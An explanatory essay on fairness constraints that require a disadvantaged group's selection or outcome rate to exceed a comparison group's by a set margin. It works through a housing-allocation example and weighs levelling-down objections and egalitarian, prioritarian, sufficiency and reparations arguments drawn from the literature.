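# Fairness Constraints That Require a Disadvantaged Group to Do Better by a Set Margin

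## What a margin constraint requires, and how it differs from equal rates

A fairness constraint is a condition on how a decision system treats groups of people. The system might rank applicants for subsidised housing, approve loans or pick patients for a treatment. It normally has a goal, such as doing the most good with the places available, and the constraint rules out some ways of reaching that goal. Most fairness constraints that researchers study limit the gap between groups, usually groups that differ in race, sex or age. A margin constraint instead requires a disadvantaged group to do better than a comparison group by at least a stated amount, for example by having a selection rate five percentage points higher.

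Mathematically, this is a constrained optimisation problem. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer can use past records to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the difference between two groups' average rewards within a tolerance. The paper's example is a service that reminds patients to collect prescriptions. Women in the records collected theirs more often than men did, and a policy tuned only to raise the overall collection rate made the difference larger. The constraint rules out that policy, so the computer must choose the best one that keeps the difference within the tolerance.

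D is the disadvantaged group, which can be the larger of the two, and C is the comparison group. The selection rate, r, is the share of a group that receives the place, loan or home. The outcome rate, u, is the share that ends up well afterwards, for example still housed two years later. Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal outcome rates. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 report from the Los Angeles homelessness authority in which Black and white people seemed to get matched to housing at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. The formulas below use r, and replacing r with u gives the version for outcomes.

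### Four rules

A parity constraint keeps the difference between the groups' rates within a tolerance δ: −δ ≤ r_D − r_C ≤ δ. If δ is zero, the rates must be equal, a condition known as statistical parity or demographic parity. Researchers also apply this idea to other quantities. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), for instance, limits the difference between two groups' average scores after the decisions have taken effect. The decision-maker must then invest in the group with the lower average, but only until the difference is within the limit.

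A zero-margin constraint, r_D − r_C ≥ 0, requires group D to do at least as well as group C but does not limit how much better D can do.

A positive margin constraint is r_D − r_C ≥ m, with m greater than zero.

A floor sets a minimum rate for each group separately (r_D ≥ f and r_C ≥ f). Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this a "minimum rate constraint" and propose it as a replacement for parity. A floor doesn't compare groups, so lowering any group's rate doesn't help a decision-maker meet it. All three comparative rules are open to that abuse, known as levelling down, because a decision-maker can close a gap, or open one in D's favour, by making C worse off without helping anyone.

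Parity limits the gap between two groups' rates in both directions, while a margin constraint limits it in only one. Guo and colleagues remove the absolute value from their constraint and get two inequalities. In the present notation, these are r_C − r_D ≤ δ, which limits how far C can get ahead of D, and r_D − r_C ≤ δ, which limits how far D can get ahead of C. A zero-margin rule keeps only the first inequality, with δ set to zero. A positive margin m also keeps only the first, but makes the tolerance negative, so the inequality becomes r_C − r_D ≤ −m.

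Equal rates violate a margin constraint, because if r_D = r_C, the difference is 0, which is less than the required margin m. The constraint also falls outside at least one standard template. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) expresses a broad family of fairness conditions as "some combination of rates is no greater than a slack" and defines the slack as non-negative, but a required lead needs a negative slack. The condition is still linear in the rates, so the change looks mathematically minor, but software built to the template might well reject a negative slack.

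A policy can satisfy both rules only if the margin m is no larger than the tolerance δ. A three-point lead, for example, meets a three-point margin and stays within a five-point tolerance. But an organisation that promises a two-point tolerance in one document and a five-point margin in another cannot keep both promises.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 300 places and 1,000 applicants, 600 in C and 400 in D. It estimates how much each applicant would benefit from a place. The estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in C and from 0 to 0.8 in D. A place may really help people in D slightly less, or the estimates may understate the help, but the arithmetic is the same either way. The agency fills every place and, within each group, takes applicants with the highest estimates first. A fairness rule therefore changes only how many places go to each group.

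With no constraint, the agency gets the most total benefit by using one cut-off for everybody. A cut-off of about 0.636 fills the 300 places, with 218 people from C and 82 from D. The other rows of the table show the best the agency can do under each rule.

| Rule | Places to C | Places to D | r_C | r_D | r_D − r_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total benefit | 218 | 82 | 36.4% | 20.5% | −15.9 points |
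| Floor of 25% | 200 | 100 | 33.3% | 25% | −8.3 points |
| Parity, no tolerance | 180 | 120 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Five-point margin | 168 | 132 | 28% | 33% | +5 points |

The last row comes from solving 600r_C + 400(r_C + 0.05) = 300, which gives r_C = 0.28. Going from maximum benefit to parity moves 38 places, and going from parity to the five-point margin moves another 12. A five-point tolerance, unlike a five-point margin, would let the agency stop at 32% for C and 27% for D.

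The table has no row for the zero-margin rule because here it gives the same result as parity. D starts out behind, so the agency raises D's rate only until the two rates are equal. The two rules give different results if we swap the ranges, so that D's estimates run up to 1 and C's only to 0.8. Maximum benefit then selects 39.1% of D and 23.9% of C. Strict parity would take about 37 places away from D. The zero-margin and five-point-margin rules would change nothing, since D already leads by 15 points.

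A floor that applies to every group's selection rate cannot produce a lead for D when places are scarce. With 300 places for 1,000 applicants, the floor can be no higher than 30%, and at 30% the rates are equal. The documentation of *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fairness methods, gives the general result that raising the lowest group's selection rate as high as a fixed capacity allows leads to demographic parity.

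A floor for one group alone can give the same result as a margin, but only for a particular number of places. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) uses such a floor, requiring the matching to include at least a set number of highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. In the example, with 300 places, a 33% floor for D alone gives D 132 places, exactly what the five-point margin gives. If a budget cut leaves 200 places, the floor still reserves 132 for D and C's rate drops to 11.3%, while the margin gives rates of 23% for D and 18% for C.

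A quota can set a margin implicitly. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes affirmative-action policies that fix a group's share of the selected people regardless of its share of the candidates, for example by requiring equal numbers of men and women. D makes up 40% of the applicants here, so any quota above 40% of the places gives D a higher selection rate. If D gets half the places, its selection rate is 37.5% and the other group's is 25%, a margin of 12.5 points. The five-point margin corresponds to a 44% quota. If D instead made up 60% of the applicants, the agency's unchanged half-and-half quota would put D 12.5 points behind.

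### Rates that measure a harm

The constraint r_D − r_C ≥ m applies when a higher rate is better for the group. Many rates measure harms instead, such as the share of qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejects, or the share of harmless defendants whom a court detains. For a harm rate h, the constraint becomes h_C − h_D ≥ m, so D's rate must be *lower* than C's by at least m. Putting a wrongful-rejection rate into the original formula would require D to have a higher wrongful-rejection rate than C.

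Which errors count as harms depends on what the system does to the people it picks. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office on a list of people likely to face another misdemeanour case, for whom staff would prepare social-service plans in advance. When a court uses such predictions to deny bail, the people harmed are those wrongly labelled high-risk, whereas in a support programme they are those the list leaves out. The researchers therefore chose to measure recall, the share of the people who did face another case that the list had included. The share missed is one minus recall, so requiring a group's recall to be higher by a margin m is the same as requiring its miss rate to be lower by m.

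With harm rates, the margin also can't be larger than C's rate, so it has to be small if the system already does little harm. If a lender wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in C, a five-point margin means it can wrongly reject at most 15% in D. If it wrongly rejects only 3% in C, D's rate would have to be negative, so the lender could comply only by wrongly rejecting more qualified applicants in C.

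### The term and its published relatives

"Margin constraint" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It is slightly awkward because "margin" in machine learning already means the distance between an individual case and the boundary at which a classifier's decision changes. Here it means a difference between two groups' rates, and a system can have a large margin in one sense without having one in the other.

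The documented form of the rule sets the margin at zero. It appears in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023), which covers the allocation of housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The paper first defines a parity constraint with a tolerance, then offers a variant for policymakers who think equal rates are not enough to repair existing disparities. The variant requires each minority group's average probability of receiving each type of housing to be at least as high as each majority group's. It has to exclude "no housing" from the types because each group's probabilities add up to one. If a minority group had to be at least as likely as a majority group to get every option, including no housing, the two groups' probabilities would have to be equal, and the rule would reduce to parity. The paper adds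 that a version for outcomes can be built in a similar way.

The five-point figures in the table are derived by replacing the zero with a positive m. This arithmetic is simple, but results that researchers report for the zero-margin rule do not necessarily hold when m is positive.

Researchers have also favoured a higher rate for a disadvantaged group without setting a margin. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built models to identify the 100 tenants a month in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, most at risk of homelessness after an eviction filing. Black people made up 14% of the county's population and 60% of those who became homeless in the data. The researchers concluded that recall should be higher for Black tenants than for white tenants, and they judged their models satisfactory because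 it was, by factors of 1.34 and 1.14. They used this criterion to assess finished models instead of building it into the optimisation.

Rodolfa and colleagues set the size of the lead as a ratio. One of the options they gave the City Attorney's Office made each group's recall proportional to how often its members returned to the system. In the expanded version of the programme, this meant a recall of 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people. The ratio has to be met exactly, so it forbids a larger lead as well as a smaller one. A ratio made sense because recall was so low. The basic list had 150 names and more than 18,000 people returned, so no group with more than 3,000 of those people could have had a five-point lead in recall. *OxonFair* similarly reports ratios because the difference between selection rates approaches zero as the rates do.

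A lead can also arise without any rule about rates. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) maximise a measure of total welfare that can give extra weight to people who have less. As they increase that weight, the protected group's selection rate rises and the other group's falls. In two of their three scenarios, if places are plentiful and the weight is heavy enough, the best policy selects everyone in the protected group. The decision-maker learns the size of the lead only after the optimisation, whereas a margin constraint sets a minimum in advance.

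## Reasons from the welfare of the worse off

The simplest argument for a margin is that people in D need the good more. If they have less money, worse health or less secure housing than people in C, a place may matter more when it goes to one of them. Most theories of how to distribute benefits support some version of this idea, but it is much harder to derive from any of them a rule that D must stay five points ahead.

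### The levelling-down objection

Two groups can become equal because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the second case to argue against the view that equality is good in itself. If that view were right, making better-off people worse off would be an improvement in one respect, even when it helped nobody.

Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* makes a version of this objection to parity rules. In one example, a hospital's software distinguishes malignant from benign tumours with 99% accuracy for majority patients and 95% for minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. The hospital can then equalise accuracy only by misdiagnosing four more majority patients in every hundred. In another example, half of the majority patients' tumours are malignant, compared with a fifth of the minority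 patients'. A perfect system would diagnose malignant tumours at different rates in the two groups, so equal rates would require wrong diagnoses. Thomsen thinks the hospital has no reason at all to equalise accuracy in the first case or diagnosis rates in the second.

Some egalitarians accept Parfit's conclusion and say that levelling down makes things better in one respect, because the result is more equal, but worse overall. Others say that a decision-maker owes people equality, whether or not it improves the outcome. Thomsen's examples also challenge this second reply, because they are about reasons for acting, not which outcome is best. Thomsen adds that egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and a diagnosis rate is a poor guide to that. Parity rules also treat a cut to a privileged group and a cut to a disadvantaged group as equally good ways of closing a gap, which few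 egalitarians would accept.

The problem also arises outside invented hospitals. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that many of the fairness measures used in machine learning lead to levelling down. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*. Software for fair classification usually minimises an overall error subject to the condition that some harm is the same in every group, but the condition doesn't specify which group's rate of harm has to change. If the harm is the share of cancers that a screening system misses, the software will often equalise the shares by missing more cancers in one group than it did before.

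Advertising provides further evidence. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US Justice Department case about discriminatory delivery of housing ads by agreeing to bring the demographic mix of the people who see such an ad closer to the mix of those eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the resulting system by running 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads with and without it. The system did what the settlement required, reducing the racial gap from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. But the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more.

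The researchers examined six pairs of ads for a hair product more closely. In four, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less. The two versions of each ad went to separate audiences, so different competition from other advertisers may explain part of the drop. But the loss was probably avoidable, since an alternative that split the budget between groups reached more people in every group. The hair ad also illustrates Thomsen's point about symmetry. Without the system, it went disproportionately to Black users and women, so the correction reduced how many of them saw it. A zero-margin rule in their favour would have let them keep their lead.

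The floors Mittelstadt and colleagues propose give nobody a reason to level down. For a harm such as missed cancers, the floor becomes a maximum level for every group. Somebody has to choose that maximum, and Goethals and colleagues compare this to how hospitals already agree on an acceptable overall sensitivity for a cancer test. The maximum can't be zero, because unnecessary tests also do harm and no hospital can test everyone.

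### Levelling down to meet a margin

A margin constraint faces the same objection as parity, and it can require a larger reduction in accuracy for the advantaged group. In Thomsen's first hospital, equal accuracy means four extra misdiagnoses per hundred majority patients, while a five-point lead for the minority means nine.

The same thing can happen in the housing example. The agency has 300 places and, with no constraint, selects 36.4% of C and 20.5% of D. It can meet a five-point margin by keeping D at 20.5% and cutting C to 15.5%. Nobody in D gains, and 125 places stay empty. The table compares this with two better ways of meeting the margin. Total benefit is the sum of the agency's estimates for the people it selects.

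| Policy | Places to C | Places to D | Places used | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 218 | 82 | 300 | 237 |
| Margin: cut C only | 93 | 82 | 175 | 145 |
| Margin: move places from C to D | 168 | 132 | 300 | 233 |
| Margin: add places for D only | 218 | 166 | 384 | 284 |

An agency that wanted to maximise total benefit would never choose the second row. The danger arises when one body sets the rule and another, with different aims, decides how to meet it. In Meta's case, the settlement set the target and the company designed the system. An agency that has to pay for each place might be happy with a rule that lets it leave 125 of them empty.

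One remedy is to require that D gain, but this alone does very little, because the agency could give D one extra place, give C 94, and still meet the margin with only 177 places in use. The rule would have to set a minimum gain for D and measure it by the number of people who benefit. Imana and colleagues point out that under Meta's settlement, balance is measured by how often an ad appears, so showing it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance.

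Requiring the agency to use all its places works better. The margin then forces D's rate up to at least 33%, because any places C loses must go to D. Where the total isn't fixed, the equivalent is to require that it not fall. Imana and colleagues recommend this for the number of times Meta shows an ad.

A stricter remedy protects both groups. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, suggest requiring equality provided that no group ends up worse off than it would have been without any fairness rule. (Their sentence reads "better off", which would defeat the condition's purpose, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the wording.) *Yielding Fairness* (2026), which deals with ranking systems, similarly considers only policies under which each group's level of objections falls or stays the same. Applied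 to a margin, such a condition leaves only the last row of the table, where the agency would need 84 more places. Goethals and colleagues note that governments often prefer to add resources and aim them at the disadvantaged group, because that is easier than asking anyone to accept less. But if the agency can't get more places, the condition rules out the margin.

All of this assumes that being selected is good for people. Baumann and colleagues describe a cancer drug that may not be good for the patients selected to receive it. They score a patient whom the drug cures without side effects at 0, an untreated patient at −0.4, and a patient who gets serious side effects at −0.8. Treatment is worth having only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%, and the hospital already treats everyone above that level. Minority patients are more prone to side effects, so fewer of them get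 the drug. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to do worse with the drug and refuse majority patients who would do better with it. Both groups would probably end up worse off. A margin would push the hospital to treat minority patients with even lower chances of avoiding side effects. For a patient with, say, a 40% chance, treatment lowers the expected score from −0.4 to −0.48.

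Using outcome rates avoids that mistake but makes another kind of levelling down possible. Suppose each estimate in the housing example is a person's chance of being housed in two years if they get a place, and that nobody without a place will be housed. With no constraint, about 30% of C and 15% of D end up housed. The agency could keep C's 218 places but give them to the 218 people in C whom they would help least. C's outcome rate would drop below 7%, putting D eight points ahead, though every place would be filled and no one in D would be better off. To rule this out, the agency must also choose, from the allocations that meet the margin, one that does the most good overall, and how reliably it can do so depends on how reliable its estimates are.

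### Four views of fair distribution

Even if these conditions prevent waste, they don't explain why D should be ahead. Baumann and colleagues turn four philosophical views into formulas for groups. In the versions below, W_D and W_C are the average welfare of people in groups D and C. If necessary, these averages include only people with an equal claim to the good.

**Equality.** The egalitarian formula is W_D = W_C. A required lead in welfare contradicts it, but a lead in *selection rates* may not. Suppose that the agency's estimates are right and that the groups are otherwise equally well off. If the agency selects 30% of each group, the average benefit is 0.255 in C and 0.204 in D, because people in D gain less from each place. Equal benefit requires 160 places for C and 140 for D, so D's selection rate is about eight points higher. If D starts out 0.1 behind on the same scale, equality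 requires 120 places for C and 180 for D, a lead of 25 points. A fixed five-point margin is too small in both cases. But if the estimates are wrong, and people in D gain as much from a place as people in C, then groups that start equally well off should have equal selection rates, and a five-point margin is too large.

The best egalitarian argument for a margin is probably that an advantage in one good can make up for a disadvantage elsewhere in people's lives. A one-sided rule suits that purpose better than parity does. But the argument supports a lead only as large as the disadvantage, and only for as long as the disadvantage lasts.

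**Maximin** requires the agency to make the lower of W_D and W_C as high as it can. John Rawls defended a version of it, the difference principle, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Levelling down violates maximin if the worst-off group could have gained instead.

With fixed resources, though, maximin produces equality. Goethals and colleagues prove this for any harm that falls as a group gets more places. Suppose some places are unused. Giving them to the group with the greatest harm would reduce that harm, so the best allocation must use every place. Now suppose that one group suffers less harm than another. Moving places from the first to the second would again reduce the greatest harm, so the best allocation must make their harms equal, even though nobody has required equality. Goethals and colleagues call this process "levelling up". A positive margin in the same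 quantity goes past equality and makes C the worst-off group, so maximin requires the agency to move places back.

**Priority.** Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Baumann and colleagues propose maximising k × W_worst + W_better, where k is greater than 1, W_worst is the average welfare of whichever group is worse off, and W_better is that of the other group. Because the formula adds group averages, it also gives each person more weight the smaller their group is. The figures here apply k to individuals instead of group averages.

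Suppose D is worse off for reasons that the housing programme can't change, and the agency counts each unit of benefit to D 1.2 times. It then selects about 31% of C and 28% of D, so D does better than it would without the weight but remains behind C. With a weight of 1.5, the agency selects 25% of C and 37.5% of D. Some weight in between would produce exactly a five-point lead with these applicants, but the principle gives no reason to choose that weight. If D catches up with C in overall welfare, the extra weight no longer applies, and the agency goes back to selecting 36.4% of C and 20.5% of D. A margin constraint would still require D to lead. Priority for the worse off therefore supports giving D extra weight while it remains worse off, rather than a standing lead.

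*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) draws on welfare economics to argue that an unweighted average is also a choice about how to distribute value. A planner can set weights to favour people on low incomes or a particular social group, or to secure a minimum for everyone, but cannot add up benefits without weighting them somehow. A neutral agency therefore cannot avoid choosing a weight, even if the choice seems arbitrary and political.

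Thomsen makes a related argument that is easy to confuse with priority. When a university has exactly 100 places, changing its ranking software changes which applicants it turns away, but not how many. Thomsen argues that some rankings can still do more harm than others, because refusal often hurts members of disadvantaged groups more, as they have less to fall back on. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the size of the harm, so it belongs in the estimates of benefit. Prioritarians add that harms of the same size matter more when the people harmed are worse off. An agency whose estimates already include the effects of poverty shouldn't raise D's weight again for the same effects, although it can still give D priority for being worse off.

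The **sufficiency** view holds that what matters is whether people have enough. The group formula requires the average welfare of each group, W_D and W_C, to reach a threshold t. Once both do, the view gives no reason to require either group to do better than the other.

Below the threshold, sufficiency often gives no reason to prefer that either group be ahead. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) uses an example in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and only forty units are available. Equal shares would kill everyone, but giving eight people five units each would save those eight. Suppose five of the ten belong to D and five to C. If all that counts is how many people have enough, saving four from each group is as good as saving all five from D and three from C. Sufficiency therefore gives no reason for or against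 the second option, even though it puts D 40 percentage points ahead in survival.

Some philosophers hold a hybrid view, mentioned in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), that people should have enough and should also relate to one another as equals. The second requirement does compare people, but equal standing is an odd basis for keeping one group permanently ahead. There is also some dispute about whether a floor is a fairness rule at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints that compare people's treatment from complaints that don't, and leaves open whether the second kind concern fairness or justice more broadly. The label matters little to someone who has fallen below the floor, but an agency that has promised "fairness" needs to know whether a floor keeps that promise.

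### Whether these theories apply to groups

Hertweck and colleagues argue that the formulas above, which all three of them helped to write, confuse groups with individuals. Theories of distributive justice mostly concern individuals, so replacing "person" with "group" and "welfare" with "average welfare" can produce rules that conflict with the original theory.

Their counterexample for sufficiency compares two groups. In the first, 95% of people are just above the threshold and 5% are far below it. In the second, 95% are just below and 5% are far above. Suppose people need 5 units to survive. If 95 people in the first group have 5.1 units and five have none, the average is 4.845. If 95 people in the second group have 4.9 and five have 10, the average is 5.155. If the rule is that a group's average must be at least 5, the second group passes even though nearly everyone in it is starving,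 and the first group fails. A margin in average welfare has the same flaw, since it would treat the second group as better off. The outcome rate used here avoids this error because it counts the people who end up well. Hertweck and colleagues' own test for sufficiency also compares the shares of people above the threshold.

The objection to maximin still applies to outcome rates, however. If the worst-off individuals belong to a group that does well on average, a rule that helps the worst-off group does nothing for them. When the housing agency goes from equal selection rates to a five-point margin, it moves 12 places from C to D. Nothing in the rule ensures that the 12 people who lose a place are better off than the 12 who gain one. Some of those who lose a place could be among the poorest applicants. A prioritarian would want the agency to look at each applicant's circumstances and to use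 group membership only where it adds information about those circumstances.

Rawls is a partial exception, because he explained the difference principle in terms of social classes and a representative worst-off person. But this gives little support for requiring a margin because, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity and gave it precedence over the difference principle.

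Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, raise a similar problem for a different theory. Sune Holm had interpreted rules that equalise a system's performance across groups as applications of John Broome's Fairness Principle. Castro and Loi reply that, in this setting, the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, and that equal group rates don't provide them. A margin doesn't provide them either. If the agency selects 33% of D by taking the highest estimates first, the people at the top of the list are certain of a place and those at the bottom have no chance.

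Hertweck and colleagues still think group comparisons are useful for a different purpose, which is to show whether a system's failures land mainly on one group. A theory of justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals, and real systems always fall short of it. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a teacher who gives every student in one group the B they deserve and every student in a small second group a C. The overall spread of grades looks fine, but the group averages reveal the bias. The researchers also compare two sets of wages in which the lowest is €10 an hour. In one, members of the two groups alternate up the pay scale. In the other, the three lowest-paid people all belong to the marginalised group. Maximin rates the two sets equally because the worst-off person earns the same in both, but the second shows signs of structural injustice.

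On this account, a group rule should normally require shortfalls to fall equally on each group. Hertweck and colleagues also allow for floors, such as requiring at least 90% of every group to reach the threshold, if the aim is to ensure that no group does too badly. A positive margin would deliberately make the system's mistakes fall more heavily on C. If the only problem is that the system makes more mistakes about D, the remedy is to remove that difference. Giving D a lead needs a further reason, such as a debt to D for past wrongs.

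## Reasons from past and continuing injustice

Three arguments for putting D ahead are based on past or continuing injustice. The *compensation* argument is that a group wronged in the past should get more than equal treatment now, because equal treatment does not make up for the wrong. The *repair* argument is that equal rates in one decision leave in place a gap in wealth or security that earlier injustice created. The *correction* argument is that recorded scores understate the merit or need of people in D, so accurate scores would give D a higher rate. People who argue for correction therefore deny that D is getting any preference.

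People can hold one of these views without the others. *Teaching Affirmative Action* (2018), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes the same point about three similar aims: offsetting past discrimination, counteracting present unfairness and achieving future equality.

Writers define "reparation" and "compensation" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, "reparation" requires a wrongful act that harmed someone, while "compensation" requires only a loss, such as hurricane damage. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Bernard Boxill uses "compensation" for measures that make future competition fair and "reparation" for making up for the past. Here, "compensation" always means making up for a past wrong. None of these philosophers wrote about margins between selection rates, so the figures below come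 from applying their arguments to the housing example.

### Compensation

An agency that turned D away for decades and now selects equal shares of both groups has stopped doing wrong but hasn't made up for what it did, just as a bicycle thief who starts treating the owner fairly still has the bicycle. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1973 paper "Preferential Hiring" is the best-known argument of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, Thomson defended job preferences for women and African Americans as redress for their past exclusion from universities and workplaces.

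A debt of this sort doesn't depend on who is worse off today. Lambrecht (2024), in *On the necessity of a pluralist theory of reparations for historical injustice*, imagines a thief who has no bicycles and steals one from someone who has 1,000. A fair distribution might give the thief some of the victim's bicycles, but the thief still has to return the stolen one and apologise. Compensation, unlike equality, maximin or priority for the worse off, could therefore justify putting D ahead even after D has caught up with C in overall welfare.

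A debt for past injustice need not take the form of a standing lead. John Locke held that reparation should be proportionate to the wrong and make good the damage, so the debt has a total and ends once that total is reached. A margin adds places in every round without setting a total. In the housing example, a five-point margin gives D 12 more places in each round than equal rates would. If the agency had once wrongly denied D 120 places, and each extra place now makes up for one of those, the margin would settle the debt in ten rounds and should then stop.

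The debt may also be too small to put D ahead. If equal treatment means one cut-off for everybody, D gets 82 of the 300 places. An agency that compensates D with 20 extra places a round would give it 102. D's selection rate would then be 25.5%, still below C's 33%. Thomson's defence was narrower still, covering only candidates as well qualified as their competitors, although Thomson suggested that it could extend further. A preference used only to break ties would change almost nothing at an agency whose estimates are rarely equal.

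Lambrecht adds that reparation has to reflect the kind of wrong it is meant to repair. Someone who steals a bicycle and then performs a dance for its owner hasn't made reparation for the theft. A margin in housing places suits a history of exclusion from housing, but it would be an odd way to make up for, say, wrongful imprisonment.

**Who benefits.** Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman objected in the 1970s that preferential hiring helps members of the group who already have good credentials, and who are the least likely to have suffered from past wrongs. Cohen, in *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, argues that such preferences help some people who have no claim to a remedy and miss others who do. The University of Texas defended its preference for Black applicants as a remedy for deprivation in the state's public schools, but the preference also covered Black applicants who had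 gone to private schools or to schools in France or India. It did not help white applicants from equally bad schools, or Black students whose schooling had left them too far behind to apply.

The force of this point depends on how the institution ranks people. A university ranks them by attainment, so its extra places tend to go to those whom injustice damaged least. A housing agency that ranks people by how much a place would help them may do better, because those whom injustice hurt most may also have most to gain, but this isn't guaranteed. When the agency in the example goes from equal rates to a five-point lead, the 12 extra people it selects from D are those with estimates between 0.536 and 0.56. The agency can't tell from the estimates whether it wronged these people.

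One reply is that a rough match is good enough. Mary Anne Warren argued in 1977 that women who receive a preference have very probably suffered from sexism, or will. In *Thinking About Affirmative Action*, Shalom compares racial preferences to the preference for veterans in US government hiring, which goes to everyone who served because nobody could work out what each person had sacrificed. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfect accuracy, but an agency has little excuse for using race alone when its records would easily let it be more accurate. Evanston, Illinois, for example, restricts its $25,000 housing grants to Black people who lived in the city between 1919 and 1968 or whose ancestors did.

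Another reply is that the wrong was done to everyone in the group. Lambrecht discusses Rahul Kumar's view that slavery gave Black Americans, as a type of person, an inferior public status that they still have. If that is right, even the Black doctor's daughter in Cohen's example, who has a degree from a fine college, has a claim. But Lambrecht points out that, on this view, people alive today can claim only for the inferior status they suffer themselves, not for their ancestors' bondage. The reply also doesn't show that all members have *equal* claims, so it doesn't answer Cohen's main demand, which is that the most injured should get the most.

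The same critics objected that preferences burden young white men, who are the least likely to be responsible for past discrimination. Locke thought that an injured person could seek reparation only from the wrongdoer. A case in Boxill's *The Morality of Reparation*, as summarized by Oxford University Press, seems to show otherwise. Dick steals Tom's bicycle and gives it to Harry, who may be blameless but must still give it back. Warren similarly thought that men who lose out to a preference have probably gained from sexism at other times.

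Harry, though, has a particular thing that belongs to Tom, whereas an applicant in C who misses out on housing never had the place and may have gained little from D's exclusion. The burden also falls very unevenly. With a five-point margin, 12 people in C miss out on places they would have received under equal rates, while the 168 whom the agency still selects from C lose nothing, and neither does anyone who didn't apply.

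Thomas Nagel denies that the losers have much to complain about. *The Policy of Preference* (2013), an essay first published in the 1970s, argues that justice doesn't require preferential policies but that they aren't seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Nagel objects in particular to tying economic rewards to credentials. This argument makes a margin permissible, but it can't show that anyone owes a debt. It also works better for jobs than for housing, because someone with a high estimate at the housing agency is claiming a home that would help them a great deal, not a reward for talent.

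The best answer to the objection about who pays for compensation is to make the wrongdoer pay. If the agency or the government behind it excluded D, that body can use taxes to fund extra places for D instead of taking places from C's applicants. Compensation therefore supports a fixed total of extra places (or money) more clearly than it supports a margin, and using a margin to move places from C to D is one of the less fair ways to compensate D.

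### Repair

Equal rates usually reduce an inherited gap, but slowly. Suppose groups C and D are the same size, 60% of C and 40% of D own homes, and a programme can provide homes for a tenth of the people who don't. If non-owners in both groups receive homes at the same rate, ownership rises to 64% in C and 46% in D, so the gap falls from 20 points to 18. If D's rate must be five points higher and the number of homes stays the same, 7% of C's non-owners and 12% of D's receive homes. Ownership then rises to 62.8% in C and 47.2% in D, and the gap falls to 15.6 points.

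In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) argue for repair in US mortgage lending. In the late 1930s a federal agency graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and gave its lowest grade to those where racial and ethnic minorities lived. The Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages there, a practice known as redlining. The researchers found that from 1940 to 2016 homes in the lowest-graded neighbourhoods were worth less than homes in other neighbourhoods within 15 kilometres. They caution that the historical data are too limited to isolate the effect of the grade. They also cite an estimate that in 2019 median wealth was $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans.

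People with less wealth make smaller down payments, and lenders approve fewer of their applications. Some studies find that automated lenders approve white and non-white applicants at equal rates once the studies adjust for the size of the loan relative to the home's value and similar factors. By many standards that is fair. So and colleagues object that this comparison takes low wealth as given, although earlier housing policy helped cause it. Their objection adds to the egalitarian argument for offsetting disadvantages because it gives a reply to people who think the wealth gap is just the result of different choices.

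However, the remedy So and colleagues examine is financial help for applicants rather than a higher approval rate. They trained a model on 2020 mortgage records to predict who would get a loan at a good interest rate, then calculated how much help each rejected Black applicant would need for the model to approve them. Of 41,830 people refused such a conventional loan, 39,028 could have got one with help. Judging by the totals, about 21,600 of them needed help with the down payment, averaging $41,256, and the rest needed help with monthly debts, averaging $205 a month. In Evanston's county, a $25,000 grant towards the down payment would have been enough for only 27% of the rejected applicants for conventional loans.

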